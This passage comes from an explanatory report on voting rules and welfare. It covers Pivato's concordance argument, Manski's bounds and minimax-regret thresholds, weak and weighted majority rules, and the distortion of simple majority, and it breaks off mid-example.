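Pivato starts from the fact that the median of any set of numbers is at most one standard deviation from the mean. So if the average utility difference between two options is more than one standard deviation from zero, the median is on the same side of zero as the average, and the majority will choose the option with higher total welfare, whatever the shape of the distribution.

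This is a demanding condition. With normal utility differences, it requires about 84% of people to be on the same side, so it mostly covers votes that are not close. The 51–49 example at the start of the report shows how much the majority and total welfare can disagree when the condition isn't met. The mean is −1.94, the median is +1 and the standard deviation is 3.00, so the gap of 2.94 between mean and median is almost at its maximum of one standard deviation.

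The same fact also means that when a majority chooses the worse option, the average loss per person compared with the better option cannot exceed one standard deviation.

Pivato's main argument for agreement concerns large populations. He assumes that each voter's utility difference comes independently from the same distribution, whose mean and median have the same sign. A large group's mean and median will probably be close to the distribution's, so they will have the same sign too. He proves the same result for several spatial models, in which each voter has an ideal policy and prefers options closer to it.

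He also shows how fast the risk of disagreement falls as the group grows. For a group of n, the chance that the group's mean has the wrong sign is at most C/n, where C is the variance of the distribution divided by the square of its mean. The chance that the median has the wrong sign falls much faster, roughly exponentially. In his worked example, 10,000 voters compare seven options, C is 10, and about 40% of voters are on the wrong side of the closest comparison. The chance that majority voting and total welfare disagree about any pair of options is then less than 2.5%. With two options there is only one comparison, and the upper limit falls to about 0.1%. For a committee of 100 comparing seven options, the same formula gives an upper limit above 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

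Pivato's argument depends heavily on its assumption about the distribution. A large population is likely to resemble the distribution it is drawn from, but this helps only if the mean and median of that distribution already agree. Suppose instead that each person has a 51% chance of gaining 1 and a 49% chance of losing 5. As the population grows, it becomes almost certain that a majority will support the proposal and that the proposal will lower total welfare.

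This is why Manski objects to calling concordance a mild assumption. He gives an example in which everyone's utility under the status quo is between 0 and 1, while the proposal would leave each person at either 0 or 1. The people who would end up at 1 vote for it. If 60% do so, average utility under the proposal must be 0.6, but the vote does not reveal average utility under the status quo. The vote is 60–40 whether everyone is currently at 0.9 or at 0.1, but the proposal lowers average utility by 0.3 in the first case and raises it by 0.5 in the second.

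Manski is right that a vote count cannot show whether the assumption holds. Pivato partly accepts this. He says it is an empirical question whether real utility distributions are reasonable, and the answer probably depends on both the society and the policy. He suggests first surveying a representative sample, perhaps about what people would be willing to pay, and relying on majority voting only if the mean and median agree. This is sensible advice, but the assumption is hard to call mild if it has to be checked with a survey for each kind of policy.

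Choosing the threshold from average gains and losses removes the need for concordance. In the 51–49 example, the proposal would need more than five-sixths of the vote, so it would fail. Schmitz and Tröger (2006), in *Garbled Elections*, prove that when members' preferences are independent and the group is sufficiently large, a vote with the best threshold captures nearly all the attainable gain. This holds as long as the average utility difference is not zero and there is a limit on how much anyone can have at stake.

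### Linked preferences

The other questionable assumption is that voters' preferences are independent. Pivato cites evidence that they are not, since people in the same community often want similar things. His result still holds when the correlation is weak, because the group's mean and median still converge to those of the distribution, but strong correlation can change which rule is best.

In *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, Schmitz and Tröger look for the best anonymous, strategy-proof rule without payments. They assume that members are alike before their preferences are known and that the two options are symmetric, but they allow members' preferences to depend on each other in any way.

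Such a rule can respond only to the number of supporters, and a proposal's chance of passing must never fall as that number rises. If a rule passed proposals with two supporters but rejected those with three, a member who wanted a proposal to pass would do better to vote against it when exactly two others supported it.

With linked preferences, unlike independent ones, average gains and losses can depend on how the vote splits. Suppose that in a committee of five, members of the majority always have an intensity of 1 and members of the minority always have an intensity of 3. The next table compares the majority's option with the minority's:

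| Split | Share of decisions | Change in total welfare if the majority wins | Share × change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 40% | 3 − 6 = −3 | −1.2 |
| 4–1 | 40% | 4 − 3 = +1 | +0.4 |
| 5–0 | 20% | +5 | +1.0 |

Letting the larger side win every vote yields an average of +0.2, the sum of the last column. The committee would do better to decide 3–2 votes by coin toss. It cannot let the minority win them, because members would then have a reason to vote dishonestly. The other votes, which the majority still wins, contribute 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4. A coin toss picks the majority's option half the time, so the gain over tossing a coin for every vote is half of each figure, or 0.1 under simple majority and 0.7 under the new rule.

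This is a *weak majority rule*, with a threshold m of more than half the members. The proposal passes if at least m members support it, fails if at least m oppose it, and goes to a coin toss otherwise. Simple majority is the weak majority rule with the lowest possible threshold.

Schmitz and Tröger's Proposition 1 shows that some weak majority rule is always best in this class. Any honest rule that treats the options alike is equivalent to choosing at random among weak majority rules and possibly a pure coin toss. Randomising between thresholds doesn't help, because an average of several rules cannot do better than the best of them.

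We can find the best threshold, m, by adding up the last column of the table one split at a time, starting with unanimous votes and moving upwards. The best m is the one with the highest running total. In the example, the total is 1.0 for unanimity, 1.4 when four votes are enough and 0.2 when three are enough, so the best m is four.

A committee that dislikes coin tosses can keep the status quo after a close vote, which turns the weak majority rule into an ordinary qualified majority rule with the same threshold. Schmitz and Tröger show that the two rules give the same expected welfare when the options are symmetric. Keeping the status quo is a mistake in some close votes and the right decision in the same votes with the options swapped, so the losses and gains balance out.

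The proposition also gives an exact test for simple majority. The test adds up the welfare effects of majority decisions, starting with the closest votes and including wider margins one at a time. Simple majority is best only if the running total never falls below zero. Raising welfare on average over all votes is not enough. Majority decisions do that in the committee of five, but the running total starts at −1.2, so a higher threshold is better.

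### Why positive links are usually harmless

Many links between members' preferences make this test easy to pass. Suppose a committee votes on military spending without knowing whether a threat will appear. If one does, everyone will favour the spending more. A member who strongly favours it should therefore expect others to favour it strongly too.

This pattern is called *affiliation*. Members' utility differences are affiliated if, at every point on the scale, a higher value for one member makes higher values for the others relatively more likely. Independence is a special case. Schmitz and Tröger prove that under affiliation, simple majority remains the best rule in the class they consider.

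Under affiliation, the average utility difference across all members cannot fall as the number of supporters rises. Because the options are symmetric, the average with k supporters is the negative of the average with n − k supporters. If k is more than half of n, the average with k supporters is therefore at least as large as its own negative, so it is zero or more. Each such split adds zero or more to the running total, so simple majority passes the test.

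Positive links can also make mistakes rarer. In de Mouzon and colleagues' election model, three independent districts with uniform margins produce inversions 12.5% of the time. If all three districts instead share the same underlying level of support, they estimate numerically that the probability is about 0.13/√n, with n voters per district. With 10,000 voters per district, that is roughly one election in 770. Inversions are rarer in this case because the districts almost always lean the same way and by similar amounts.

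If members' preferences are independent, they all still favour simple majority after learning their own preferences, but they may not if their preferences are affiliated. Schmitz and Tröger study three-member committees in which a common factor makes everyone more likely to gain or everyone more likely to lose. All members prefer simple majority if no more than half of votes are unanimous. If unanimity is more common, members with mild preferences would rather toss a coin after a 2–1 vote. Someone who barely supports a proposal learns little from her own preference about how the other two will vote, but she knows that they will probably vote the same way as each other. If the vote is 2–1, she is therefore more likely to be alone than in the majority.

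### When majorities are mild and minorities are intense

Members' preferences can fail the affiliation condition even when members usually favor the same option. Schmitz and Tröger construct a three-member example in which this failure makes simple majority a poor rule. The version below simplifies their probabilities.

There are two equally likely kinds of proposal. With the first kind, each member independently has a 90% chance of losing 1 and a 10% chance of gaining 3. Such a proposal might slightly inconvenience most people and greatly help a few. With the second kind, each member independently has a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 3.

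Any two members are on the same side 82% of the time, so their votes are strongly positively correlated. But their utility differences are not affiliated, because a member who gains 3 knows that the proposal is of the first kind and that each of the others will probably lose 1.

Consider a vote in which one member supports a proposal and two oppose it. There is a 90% chance that passing it gives the supporter 3 and costs the opponents 1 each, which raises total welfare by 1. There is a 10% chance that it gives the supporter 1 and costs the opponents 3 each, which lowers total welfare by 5. On average, passing the proposal raises total welfare by 0.4. By symmetry, when two members support a proposal and one opposes it, passing it lowers total welfare by 0.4 on average. In both cases, the outcome the minority prefers gives higher total welfare 90% of the time.

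Several rules do better than simple majority here:

| Rule | Expected change in total welfare | Share of attainable gain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 1.04 | 81% |
| One member, chosen at random, decides | 1.08 | 84% |
| Unanimous votes decide, otherwise a coin toss | 1.10 | 85% |
| Proposal passes if one or three members support it | 1.15 | 90% |
| Full information | 1.29 | 100% |

The weak majority rule with m = 3 is the best rule that always makes honesty the best choice. Even picking one member to decide beats simple majority, because the minority then sometimes wins.

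The absurd-looking rule that passes proposals with an odd number of supporters lets the minority win every 2–1 vote. Schmitz and Tröger show that members vote honestly under it if they expect the others to. In this version, a supporter thinks there is an 82% chance that the other two agree with each other. If they do, her vote in favour makes the number of supporters odd, so the proposal passes. But if she learned that they disagreed, she would want to vote against her own preference. One leaked vote could make the rule unworkable, so a real committee should prefer the weak majority rule despite its slightly lower expected welfare.

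The odd-number rule is incentive-compatible and produces more welfare than every threshold rule. No incentive-compatible rule can do this when members' preferences are independent. Schmitz and Tröger do not describe the best rule for linked preferences in general.

### How to recognise the problem

A committee can lose welfare because stakes are very unequal, or because minorities reliably care more than majorities. These problems need different remedies.

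To check for unequal stakes, a committee can estimate r from a survey of how much past decisions mattered to each member. If c is the standard deviation of intensity divided by its average, r equals 1/√(1 + c²). When the standard deviation is as large as the average, about 29% of the attainable gain is lost. Suppose that on a typical issue, 95 members of a group of 100 have an intensity of 1, the other five have an intensity of 20, and each member is independently as likely to gain as to lose. Then r is about 0.43, and the vote agrees with total welfare only about 59% of the time if a coin toss settles ties. (The large-group formula gives 64%, which is too high here because five members dominate the total.)

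This is close to the worst pattern that Schmitz and Tröger identify in *Garbled Elections*, in which a few members have as much at stake as anyone can and the rest are almost unaffected. The votes of the rest carry almost no information about total welfare but count as much as the others. If members' preferences are independent, changing the threshold will not recover this loss. The committee needs some way for members to show how strongly they feel, or advance knowledge of who has the most at stake.

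The committee can check for intense minorities by grouping past votes by margin and comparing the average intensity of the losers with that of the winners. In a 5–4 vote, the losing option would have given more total welfare if the losers cared more than 1.25 times as much as the winners on average. In a 7–2 vote, they would have to care more than 3.5 times as much. A few such votes prove little, because chance produces them even when members are independent, as it did in 3 of the 32 cases above. But if the losers regularly have more at stake in total than the winners across many close votes with similar margins, a higher threshold is likely to help.

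Separate thresholds for different kinds of proposal may help even more. In the last three-member example, the usual formula requires one vote out of three for the first kind and all three for the second. Within each kind, every supporter gains the same amount and every opponent loses the same amount, so the committee can work out total welfare exactly from the number of votes and achieve the entire attainable gain. Real proposals are harder to classify, and members will have reason to argue for whichever category favours their side. The committee should therefore agree on the categories before it knows which proposals will fall into them.

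## Giving more votes to members with more at stake

A committee may not know how strongly each member feels about a particular proposal, but it may know that some members usually have more to gain or lose than others. When an academic department decides whether to hire someone, for example, the professors in the candidate's field usually have the most at stake. The committee can therefore give more votes to the members who usually have more at stake.

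### The weighted rule

Suppose again that members' utility differences are independent, but let each member have her own averages. Member i gains Gᵢ on average when she supports a proposal and loses Lᵢ on average when she opposes one. After the vote, the designer should expect each supporter to gain her own Gᵢ and each opponent to lose her own Lᵢ, so the proposal should pass when

(sum of Gᵢ over supporters) > (sum of Lᵢ over opponents).

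A vote for the proposal counts as the voter's average gain, Gᵢ, and a vote against it as her average loss, Lᵢ. The proposal passes if the supporters' Gᵢ sum to more than the opponents' Lᵢ. Azrieli (2015), in *The Price of “One Person, One Vote”*, turns this into an ordinary weighted vote by adding the supporters' Lᵢ to both sides of the inequality. Each member then has a single weight, Gᵢ + Lᵢ, and the proposal passes if its supporters' weights sum to more than the total of Lᵢ over the whole committee. When all members have the same averages, this condition becomes k(G + L) > nL, the threshold for identical members.

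Azrieli and colleagues give the example of a homeowners' association that votes on projects such as renovating a pool, which matter more to some members than to others. With five members, the numbers might look like this:

| Member | Average gain | Average loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 17 | 13 | 30 |

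Under the weighted rule, a project passes if its supporters have a combined weight of more than 13. If A and B support a project and the other three members oppose it, it loses 3–2 under simple majority, even though the supporters expect to gain 13 and the opponents expect to lose only 6. The weighted rule passes it because A and B have a combined weight of 20. If the two sides swap, the weighted rule rejects the project, while simple majority passes it even though the expected loss of 7 exceeds the expected gain of 4.

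Under the weighted rule, A has the most power, but she needs one ally to pass a project, and B can pass one without her if two of the other three agree. A's vote decides the outcome in 11 of the 16 ways the others can vote, B's in five, and each other member's in three. If each member is equally likely to support or oppose a project, the weighted rule raises total welfare by an average of 4.34 per project compared with always keeping the status quo. Simple majority, the best equal-vote rule in this case, raises it by 3.81.

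*Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules* (Azrieli and Kim, 2014) shows that the association can't improve on the weighted rule by asking members how much they care about each project, if it uses no payments and wants honest answers. As with identical members, any rule that uses intensities and leads members to answer honestly has an ordinal equivalent with the same expected welfare. The weighted rule is the best ordinal rule because, for every possible set of supporters, it makes the choice with the higher expected welfare.

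Azrieli and Kim also prove a result that doesn't depend on adding up utilities. Suppose members compare rules when they know their own utility differences but not anyone else's. An incentive-compatible rule is efficient if no other such rule would make one member better off without making another worse off. The efficient rules are exactly the weighted majority rules. (The earlier result that only dictatorships are efficient used a stricter standard, which also compares a rule with alternatives that members would answer dishonestly.)

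Simple majority is also a weighted majority rule, with equal weights. So even if a group's members have unequal stakes, there is no change from equal votes that everyone would welcome. Giving more weight to members with high stakes would help them at the expense of the rest.

### Members who represent populations

On some committees, each member votes on behalf of a country or district. *On the Weights of Nations* (Barberà and Jackson, 2006) derives the best voting weights for a union of countries with one representative each. A country's weight is the expected net gain to its citizens from a proposal its representative votes for. For example, if all citizens care equally and 62% of them favour a proposal while 38% oppose it, the net gain is 24% of the population.

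A country's best voting weight depends on how many citizens it has and how much they agree with each other. In Barberà and Jackson's first example, two countries have one citizen each and a third has three. Each citizen gets 1 if their preferred option wins and −1 if it loses, and preferences are independent. Weights of 1, 1 and 3 would let the third country decide every vote, for an expected total payoff of 1.5. But when that country votes by majority, its majority outnumbers its minority by only 1.5 people on average. The best weights are therefore 1, 1 and 1.5. These give the same results as one vote per country and raise the expected total payoff to 1.75.

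To extend this to real populations, Barberà and Jackson divide each country into equal-sized blocks, such as farmers or union members. Everyone in a block wants the same thing, and different blocks have independent preferences. There are two main cases:

- **Blocks have the same size everywhere**, so larger countries have more of them. The winning side's average lead then grows roughly with the square root of the population. A country with 100 times as many people should have about ten times the weight.
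- **Every country has the same number of blocks**, so larger countries have larger blocks. Weights should then be proportional to population.

These two cases correspond to rival proposals for the Council of the European Union. The Nice Treaty of 2000 gave large countries less weight than their share of the population, while the draft Constitution of 2003 made weights proportional to population. With blocks of one million people, Germany, which has 83 blocks, gets a weight of 7.3, and France, which has 59, gets 6.2. Weights calculated this way explain 96% of the variation in the Nice weights, compared with 81% for weights proportional to population.

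This fit doesn't show that the Nice weights were right, because Barberà and Jackson did not measure how opinion divides within each country. They think the truth lies between the two cases. Luxembourg and Malta surely have more than one block each, but fewer than the largest countries do.

The threshold depends on how much more intensely people oppose changes than support them, and a designer can set it without reconsidering the weights. The Nice threshold of 73.9% would be best if opposition were roughly three times as intense as support, and the Constitution's 65% if it were about 1.86 times.

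A country whose losses are exceptionally large may need a veto. Suppose three countries vote on a proposal. A vote for it indicates a net gain of 1, and a vote against it indicates a net loss of 1, or of more than 2 if the third country casts it. The proposal should then pass only if the third country and at least one other support it. Weights of 1, 1 and 2, with more than 2.5 needed to pass, give exactly this result, although Barberà and Jackson state that ordinary weights cannot express the rule.

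All of this assumes that preferences are independent across countries. If they are linked, one country's vote also provides information about citizens elsewhere, and the best rule may be much more complicated than a weighted vote.

### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend unequal votes on democratic grounds. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), they argue that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. This principle supports equal votes when stakes are roughly equal, which they find a reasonable assumption for major political decisions. It also implies that everyone with a stake should have some power.

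The weights that maximize welfare can make power disproportionate to stakes, which a utilitarian can accept but someone who wants proportional power cannot. In Barberà and Jackson's model, if three countries have one, one and five equal-sized blocks, their weights are 1, 1 and 1.88. Any two countries can then outvote the third, so the rule amounts to one vote per country. If the largest country has seven blocks instead, its weight rises to 2.19 and it decides every vote, even though citizens of the other two countries care just as much.

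Egalitarians may want different weights. *Welfarist evaluations of decision rules for boards of representatives* considers constituencies in which everyone has the same interests. Maximizing total welfare then requires weights proportional to population, while equalizing welfare between people requires equal weights. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby also favour weighting votes by how much a decision affects each person, but they reject Brighouse and Fleurbaey's version and base their own on personal autonomy.

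The main objection is that unequal votes make people political unequals. The philosopher Niko Kolodny holds that "if a procedure gives anyone a say, it should give everyone an equal say", and Elizabeth Anderson holds that every citizen is entitled to the same number of votes. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism*, which quotes Kolodny, argues against both views on the grounds that weights based on stakes need not create unequal relations between people.

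Giving some members extra votes is more worrying if the same people always get them. If the pool matters most to A and the car park matters most to D, each can have more say on one issue and less on the other, and neither ranks above the other. But according to Cicero, wealthier and older citizens in ancient Rome had more voting power, partly because they had more to lose. Azrieli (2018), in *The price of ‘one person, one vote’*, the published version of his earlier draft, adds a utilitarian argument for equal votes. They maximize expected welfare if a group must use one rule for many decisions and nobody systematically has more at stake than anyone else.

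### Who sets the weights

A group cannot set weights by asking members how much they have at stake, because everyone would have a reason to exaggerate. Someone has to estimate stakes from facts that members can't easily manipulate, such as population, share ownership or how close they live to a project. That person also has to compare utility between people, which requires an ethical judgement. In their block model, Barberà and Jackson avoid the issue by giving every citizen an intensity of 1. Azrieli interprets intensity as willingness to pay, but this would tend to give richer members more votes even when they care no more than anyone else.

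Fortunately, weights can be fairly inaccurate and still do most of the good. Kikuchi shows that in large committees of group representatives, expected welfare rises with a cosine measure of how proportional the weights are. There is a simple version for individual members whose intensities are fixed and who are equally likely to support or oppose a proposal. In a large group where no one dominates, the share of the attainable gain over a coin toss is

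Σwᵢaᵢ / √(Σwᵢ² · Σaᵢ²),

where wᵢ is a member's weight and aᵢ is her intensity. With equal weights, this is the same r that measured the loss from majority voting.

Suppose half the members have an intensity of 1 and half have an intensity of 3. Equal votes capture 89% of the attainable gain. Giving the members with an intensity of 3 either two or five votes each captures 99%. But if the designer mistakenly gives three votes each to the members who care less, the share falls to 60%.

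Rough categories agreed in advance are therefore usually good enough, and they give members less to argue about than precise weights. When the group is unsure who has more at stake, equal votes are safer, because giving extra votes to the wrong people can reduce total welfare much more than giving them to nobody.

### The price of one person, one vote

Azrieli defines the *price of one person, one vote* as the share of expected welfare a group loses by using the best equal-vote rule instead of the best weighted rule. His draft measures welfare relative to a coin toss. The published version counts a member's stake if her preferred option wins and zero otherwise. By that measure, a coin toss achieves half of the total stakes on average, so the same loss is a smaller percentage of welfare.

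The next table shows both measures for three members who are equally likely to support or oppose a proposal and whose average gains equal their average losses. Their stakes always add up to 12.

| Stakes | Best weighted rule | Price, measured from a coin toss | Price, counting winners' stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | Simple majority | 0% | 0% |
| 6, 3, 3 | Simple majority | 0% | 0% |
| 8, 2, 2 | First member decides | 25% | 10% |
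| 10, 1, 1 | First member decides | 40% | 18% |
| Almost 12, almost 0, almost 0 | First member decides | 50% | 25% |

Equal votes lose no welfare here when inequality is moderate, because a member with a stake of 6 should not outvote two members who have 3 each. Azrieli proves that when members are equally likely to support proposals, moving some stake from a high-stakes member to a low-stakes one never increases the welfare lost by using equal votes instead of the best weighted rule, as long as the transfer doesn't leave the two further apart than before. The transfer doesn't change expected welfare under equal votes, which depends only on the total stake, but it leaves less inequality for a weighted rule to correct for.

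The loss from giving every member one vote also shrinks when members tend to agree. If members with stakes of 8, 2 and 2 each support 90% of proposals, the loss falls from 25% to about 7% of weighted voting's gain over a coin toss, because most votes are so lopsided that both rules give the same result. These patterns may not hold if some members are more likely than others to support proposals. Azrieli found cases in which making stakes more equal then increases the loss.

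In the worst case, one member has nearly everything at stake and the others are almost indifferent, with each equally likely to take either side. A weighted rule lets that member decide. Under equal votes in a committee of n, the price measured from a coin toss is

1 − C(n − 1, ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋) / 2ⁿ⁻¹,

where C is the number of ways to choose that many of the other members. Counting winners' stakes instead gives exactly half as much. In a committee of five, the member who cares gets her way 69% of the time, and the two prices are 62.5% and 31.25%. In a group of 10,000, she does hardly better than a coin toss, and the prices are about 99% and just under 50%.

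### Can a rule treat everyone alike and still use intensity?

Azrieli and colleagues prove that a committee of two that insists on formal equality cannot recover any of this loss by letting members report how strongly they feel, however different the members are. The best anonymous rule, meaning one that treats both members' reports alike, either requires both votes or passes a proposal with one. This equal treatment limits how strongly the outcome can respond to each member, and one of the two thresholds always does as well as that limit allows.

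With three or more members, a cardinal rule can do better. In Azrieli and colleagues' example, two high-stakes members almost always each gain 10 or lose 100, and a third member almost always gains or loses 1. For each member, the gain and the loss are equally likely. Each member also has a tiny chance of having one of the other intensities, and the welfare figures below are the limits as that chance approaches zero.

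The best ordinal anonymous rule is unanimity, because if one member opposes a proposal, there is about a two-thirds chance that she is one of the two who would lose 100. All three members support a proposal one time in eight and then gain 21 in total, so expected welfare is 21/8, or about 2.6.

The cardinal rule passes a proposal in four situations, whichever members make the reports:

| Reports | Unanimity | Cardinal rule |
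|---|---|---|
| All positive | Pass | Pass |
| 10, 10 and −1 | Fail | Pass |
| 1, 1 and −100 | Fail | Pass |
| −100, −100 and −100 | Fail | Pass |
| Anything else | Fail | Fail |

All of the extra welfare comes from the second row, where both high-stakes members gain 10 and the third member loses 1. This happens one time in eight, so passing these proposals adds 19/8. Expected welfare rises to 5, as much as someone who could see every utility difference would achieve.

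Honest reporting depends on the next two rows, even though they look absurd. Without the last one, a third member who opposed a proposal could report −100 instead of −1 and be certain to block it. With that row, if she reports −100, the proposal passes whenever both others also report −100, which happens a quarter of the time. If she reports −1, it passes whenever both others report 10, which also happens a quarter of the time, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

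The third row likewise keeps high-stakes members from exaggerating their gains. If one of them reports 10, the proposal has a 50% chance of passing. Without that row, a report of 1 would lead to only a 25% chance, and a high-stakes member who really gained only 1 would report 10.

The third member has no influence, because the proposal has a 25% chance of passing whatever she reports. The rule doesn't use members' names, but the typical size of a member's reports reveals who she is. The rule therefore gives high-stakes members more power, much as unequal weights would, but less openly. It won't satisfy anyone who objects to unequal influence itself.

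The rule also breaks down easily when a member learns the others' reports. If the third member opposes a proposal and learns that the other two have both reported 10, she can block it by reporting −100. If she supports a proposal and learns that they have both reported −100, the same report passes it, so she gains 1 and each of them loses 100.

Members can have a reason to misreport even without a leak. Suppose that the high-stakes members each support 60% of proposals instead of 50%, and report truthfully. A third member who opposes a proposal can then cut its chance of passing from 36% to 16% by reporting −100 instead of −1. After that report, the proposal passes only if both of the others lose 100 from it.

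Even when everyone knows the right probabilities, the rule needs small adjustments to allow for the rare intensities. Azrieli and colleagues prove that suitable adjustments exist and provide code to calculate them, but have no general formula. They also note that no cardinal rule could meet a requirement that honesty be best whatever the others report. Other researchers have shown that no cardinal rule is possible either if small changes in reports can cause only small changes in a proposal's chance of passing.

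A group willing to name its high-stakes members can achieve the same expected welfare of 5 with a much simpler rule. The weighted formula gives the first two members a weight of 110 each and the third a weight of 2, and a proposal needs more than 201 to pass. It passes exactly when both high-stakes members support it. No member has a reason to vote dishonestly, even if she knows how the others will vote.

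## Choosing a threshold when nothing is known about intensity

Every threshold so far relies on an estimate of how much supporters and opponents have at stake. A group voting on something new may have no such estimate, and no good reason to accept Pivato's concordance condition, which requires the vote and total welfare to agree. Manski works out what such a group can still learn from a vote if it knows how well off people are now.

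### What the vote reveals

Manski measures everyone's utility on a common scale from 0 to 1. *Status quo welfare* is the average utility under the status quo, which a planner can in principle observe because people are already living with it. The vote is the only evidence about the proposal, because nobody has lived with it yet. Everyone votes for the option that gives them more utility.

Someone who votes for the proposal expects it to leave her somewhere between her present utility and 1. Someone who votes against it expects to end up somewhere between 0 and her present utility. Let p be the share who vote for the proposal, s the supporters' average utility under the status quo, and t the opponents' average utility under the status quo. The welfare of the proposal must then lie between

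ps and p + (1 − p)t.

At the lower limit, supporters gain almost nothing and opponents fall to 0. At the upper limit, supporters rise to 1 and opponents lose almost nothing.

Suppose everyone's utility is now 0.8 and 60% vote for the proposal. The lower limit is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the upper limit is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. The vote has narrowed the range, but the proposal could still be much worse than the status quo or somewhat better.

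This happens in every vote that isn't unanimous. Status quo welfare equals ps + (1 − p)t, which always lies between the two limits, so even a vote of 99% to 1% doesn't prove that the proposal is better. Manski had derived a simpler version of the bound in 1990 to estimate the average probability people assign to an event from their yes/no answers about whether it will happen.

### Three ways to decide

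*Maximin* chooses the option with the best worst case. In the example, the status quo gives 0.8 for certain and the proposal might give only 0.48, so maximin keeps the status quo. It does so after every divided vote, because the lower limit on the proposal's welfare is always below status quo welfare. A group that follows maximin therefore has no reason to hold a vote. If everyone's welfare is 0.1 under the status quo and 99% vote for change, the proposal's welfare could be anywhere from 0.099 to 0.991. Keeping the status quo avoids a possible loss of 0.001 but gives up a possible gain of 0.891.

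Under *minimax regret*, a group makes the choice whose largest possible shortfall from the better option is smallest. In the example, keeping the status quo could fall short by up to 0.92 − 0.8 = 0.12, and adopting the proposal by up to 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32. The group therefore keeps the status quo, even though a 60% majority wants change.

In general, the largest possible regret from keeping the status quo is p(1 − s), which is what the group misses if every supporter would have risen to 1. The largest possible regret from adopting the proposal is (1 − p)t, the loss if every opponent falls to 0. The proposal should pass when

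p(1 − s) > (1 − p)t.

Adding ps to both sides turns this into p > ps + (1 − p)t. The right-hand side is status quo welfare, so the proposal passes if its vote share is larger than status quo welfare. The planner doesn't need to know s and t separately.

The threshold is again L/(G + L), but G and L are now the largest possible gain and loss instead of the averages. Someone at 0.8 can gain at most 0.2 and lose at most 0.8, so the threshold is 80%.

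The third approach is to assign probabilities to the proposal's possible welfare levels and compare its expected welfare with that of the status quo. Manski considers a planner whose best guess is the midpoint of the range, halfway between status quo welfare and the vote share. In the example the midpoint is 0.70, so this planner also keeps the status quo. She always makes the same choice as a planner who minimizes maximum regret.

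Simple majority follows instead from a prior that treats gains and losses alike. If supporters expect to gain 0.1 on average and opponents expect to lose 0.1, the proposal's expected welfare is 0.8 + 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.82, and it passes.

Either prior could be called even-handed. The midpoint prior gives equal weight to every utility a person could end up with, so among people starting from 0.8, opponents lose 0.4 on average and supporters gain 0.1. The other prior gives equal weight to gains and losses of the same size, so nobody starting from 0.8 can lose more than 0.2. It seems more realistic for routine decisions that change people's lives only slightly, while the midpoint prior suits proposals that could ruin some of their opponents.

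The next table applies the rules to four votes in which everyone has the same utility under the status quo.

| Status quo welfare | Vote for the proposal | Possible welfare of the proposal | Largest regret from staying | Largest regret from changing | Maximin | Minimax regret | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60% | 0.48 to 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.32 | Keep | Keep | Adopt |
| 0.8 | 85% | 0.68 to 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.12 | Keep | Adopt | Adopt |
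| 0.5 | 60% | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Keep | Adopt | Adopt |
| 0.3 | 40% | 0.12 to 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.18 | Keep | Adopt | Keep |

In the last row, a minority can change the status quo under minimax regret, because people who are badly off have more room to gain than to lose. Manski knows of no existing voting procedure whose threshold rises with status quo welfare. Simple majority, three-fifths and two-thirds requirements all stay the same whatever that welfare is. He thinks societies that aim to maximize utilitarian welfare should seriously consider a threshold that rises with it.

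A group that applied the rule mechanically could adopt a proposal and then reverse it. After adopting the proposal in the last row, the group's welfare is at most 0.58. If it then voted on going back, 60% would be in favour, which is above the new threshold. To avoid this, the group has to remember that the old status quo gave 0.3 and compare the two figures.

### Where the scale begins and ends

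Manski's rule needs no information about the distribution of gains and losses, but it depends heavily on the scale. Health economists use a similar scale for the quality-adjusted life year, with 0 for being dead and 1 for perfect health. Going from 0.2 to 0.4 counts as much as going from 0.6 to 0.8. Some studies let people rate very bad health as worse than death, below 0. If the scale ran from −0.5 to 1, a status quo of 0.8 would be 87% of the way up, so the threshold would rise from 80% to 87%. If the scale ran from 0 to 2 because the proposal could make people far better off than anyone is today, the threshold would fall to 40% and the proposal in the first row would pass.

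The relevant scale is the range of effects the proposal could have on people, which is usually much narrower than the whole range of human well-being. If nobody can gain more than g or lose more than l, minimax regret requires a vote share above l/(g + l). For a change in meeting times that could raise or lower anyone's utility by at most 0.05, the threshold is a simple majority. For a policy that could raise someone's utility by up to 0.05 or lower it by up to 0.45, the threshold is 90%. A group that knows nothing about average stakes may still agree on these two limits, which are easier to defend than a figure for everyone's present welfare. But setting them requires a common unit for comparing people's welfare, which raises the difficulties Robbins described.

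Asking people to report their present utility would let them exaggerate again. If all supporters report 0 to lower the threshold and all opponents report 1 to raise it, the rule reverts to simple majority. Health records or incomes would be safer evidence.

Manski also assumes compulsory voting, though he notes that a vote by a large random sample would do almost as well.

### The worst-case ratio

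Computer scientists usually measure the worst case as a ratio. The *distortion* of a voting rule is the largest possible ratio of the best option's welfare to the chosen option's welfare, across all utilities consistent with the votes. A distortion of 3 means that the chosen option always provides at least a third of the welfare of the best one. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) credits Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein with introducing the measure in 2006. The measure uses each person's utility from each option, which must be zero or more, instead of the difference between their utilities from the two options.

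Without limits on utility, simple majority has infinite distortion, meaning that the better option's total welfare can exceed the winner's by any factor. Suppose 99 people get 0.01 from the proposal and nothing from the status quo, while one person gets 1 million from the status quo and nothing from the proposal. The proposal wins with a total welfare of 0.99, and replacing the million with a larger number increases the ratio without limit. A coin toss does better by this measure, because its expected welfare is always at least half that of the better option. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* that votes reveal little about welfare without some restriction on utilities.

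The usual restriction is that each voter's utilities sum to 1. With two options, someone who is nearly indifferent has a utility of about 1/2 for each, and someone with the strongest possible preference has 1 for one option and 0 for the other. This limits intensity but still lets it vary between voters.

The distortion of simple majority is then 3. An example from Anshelevich and colleagues, with 100 voters, shows how it gets there:

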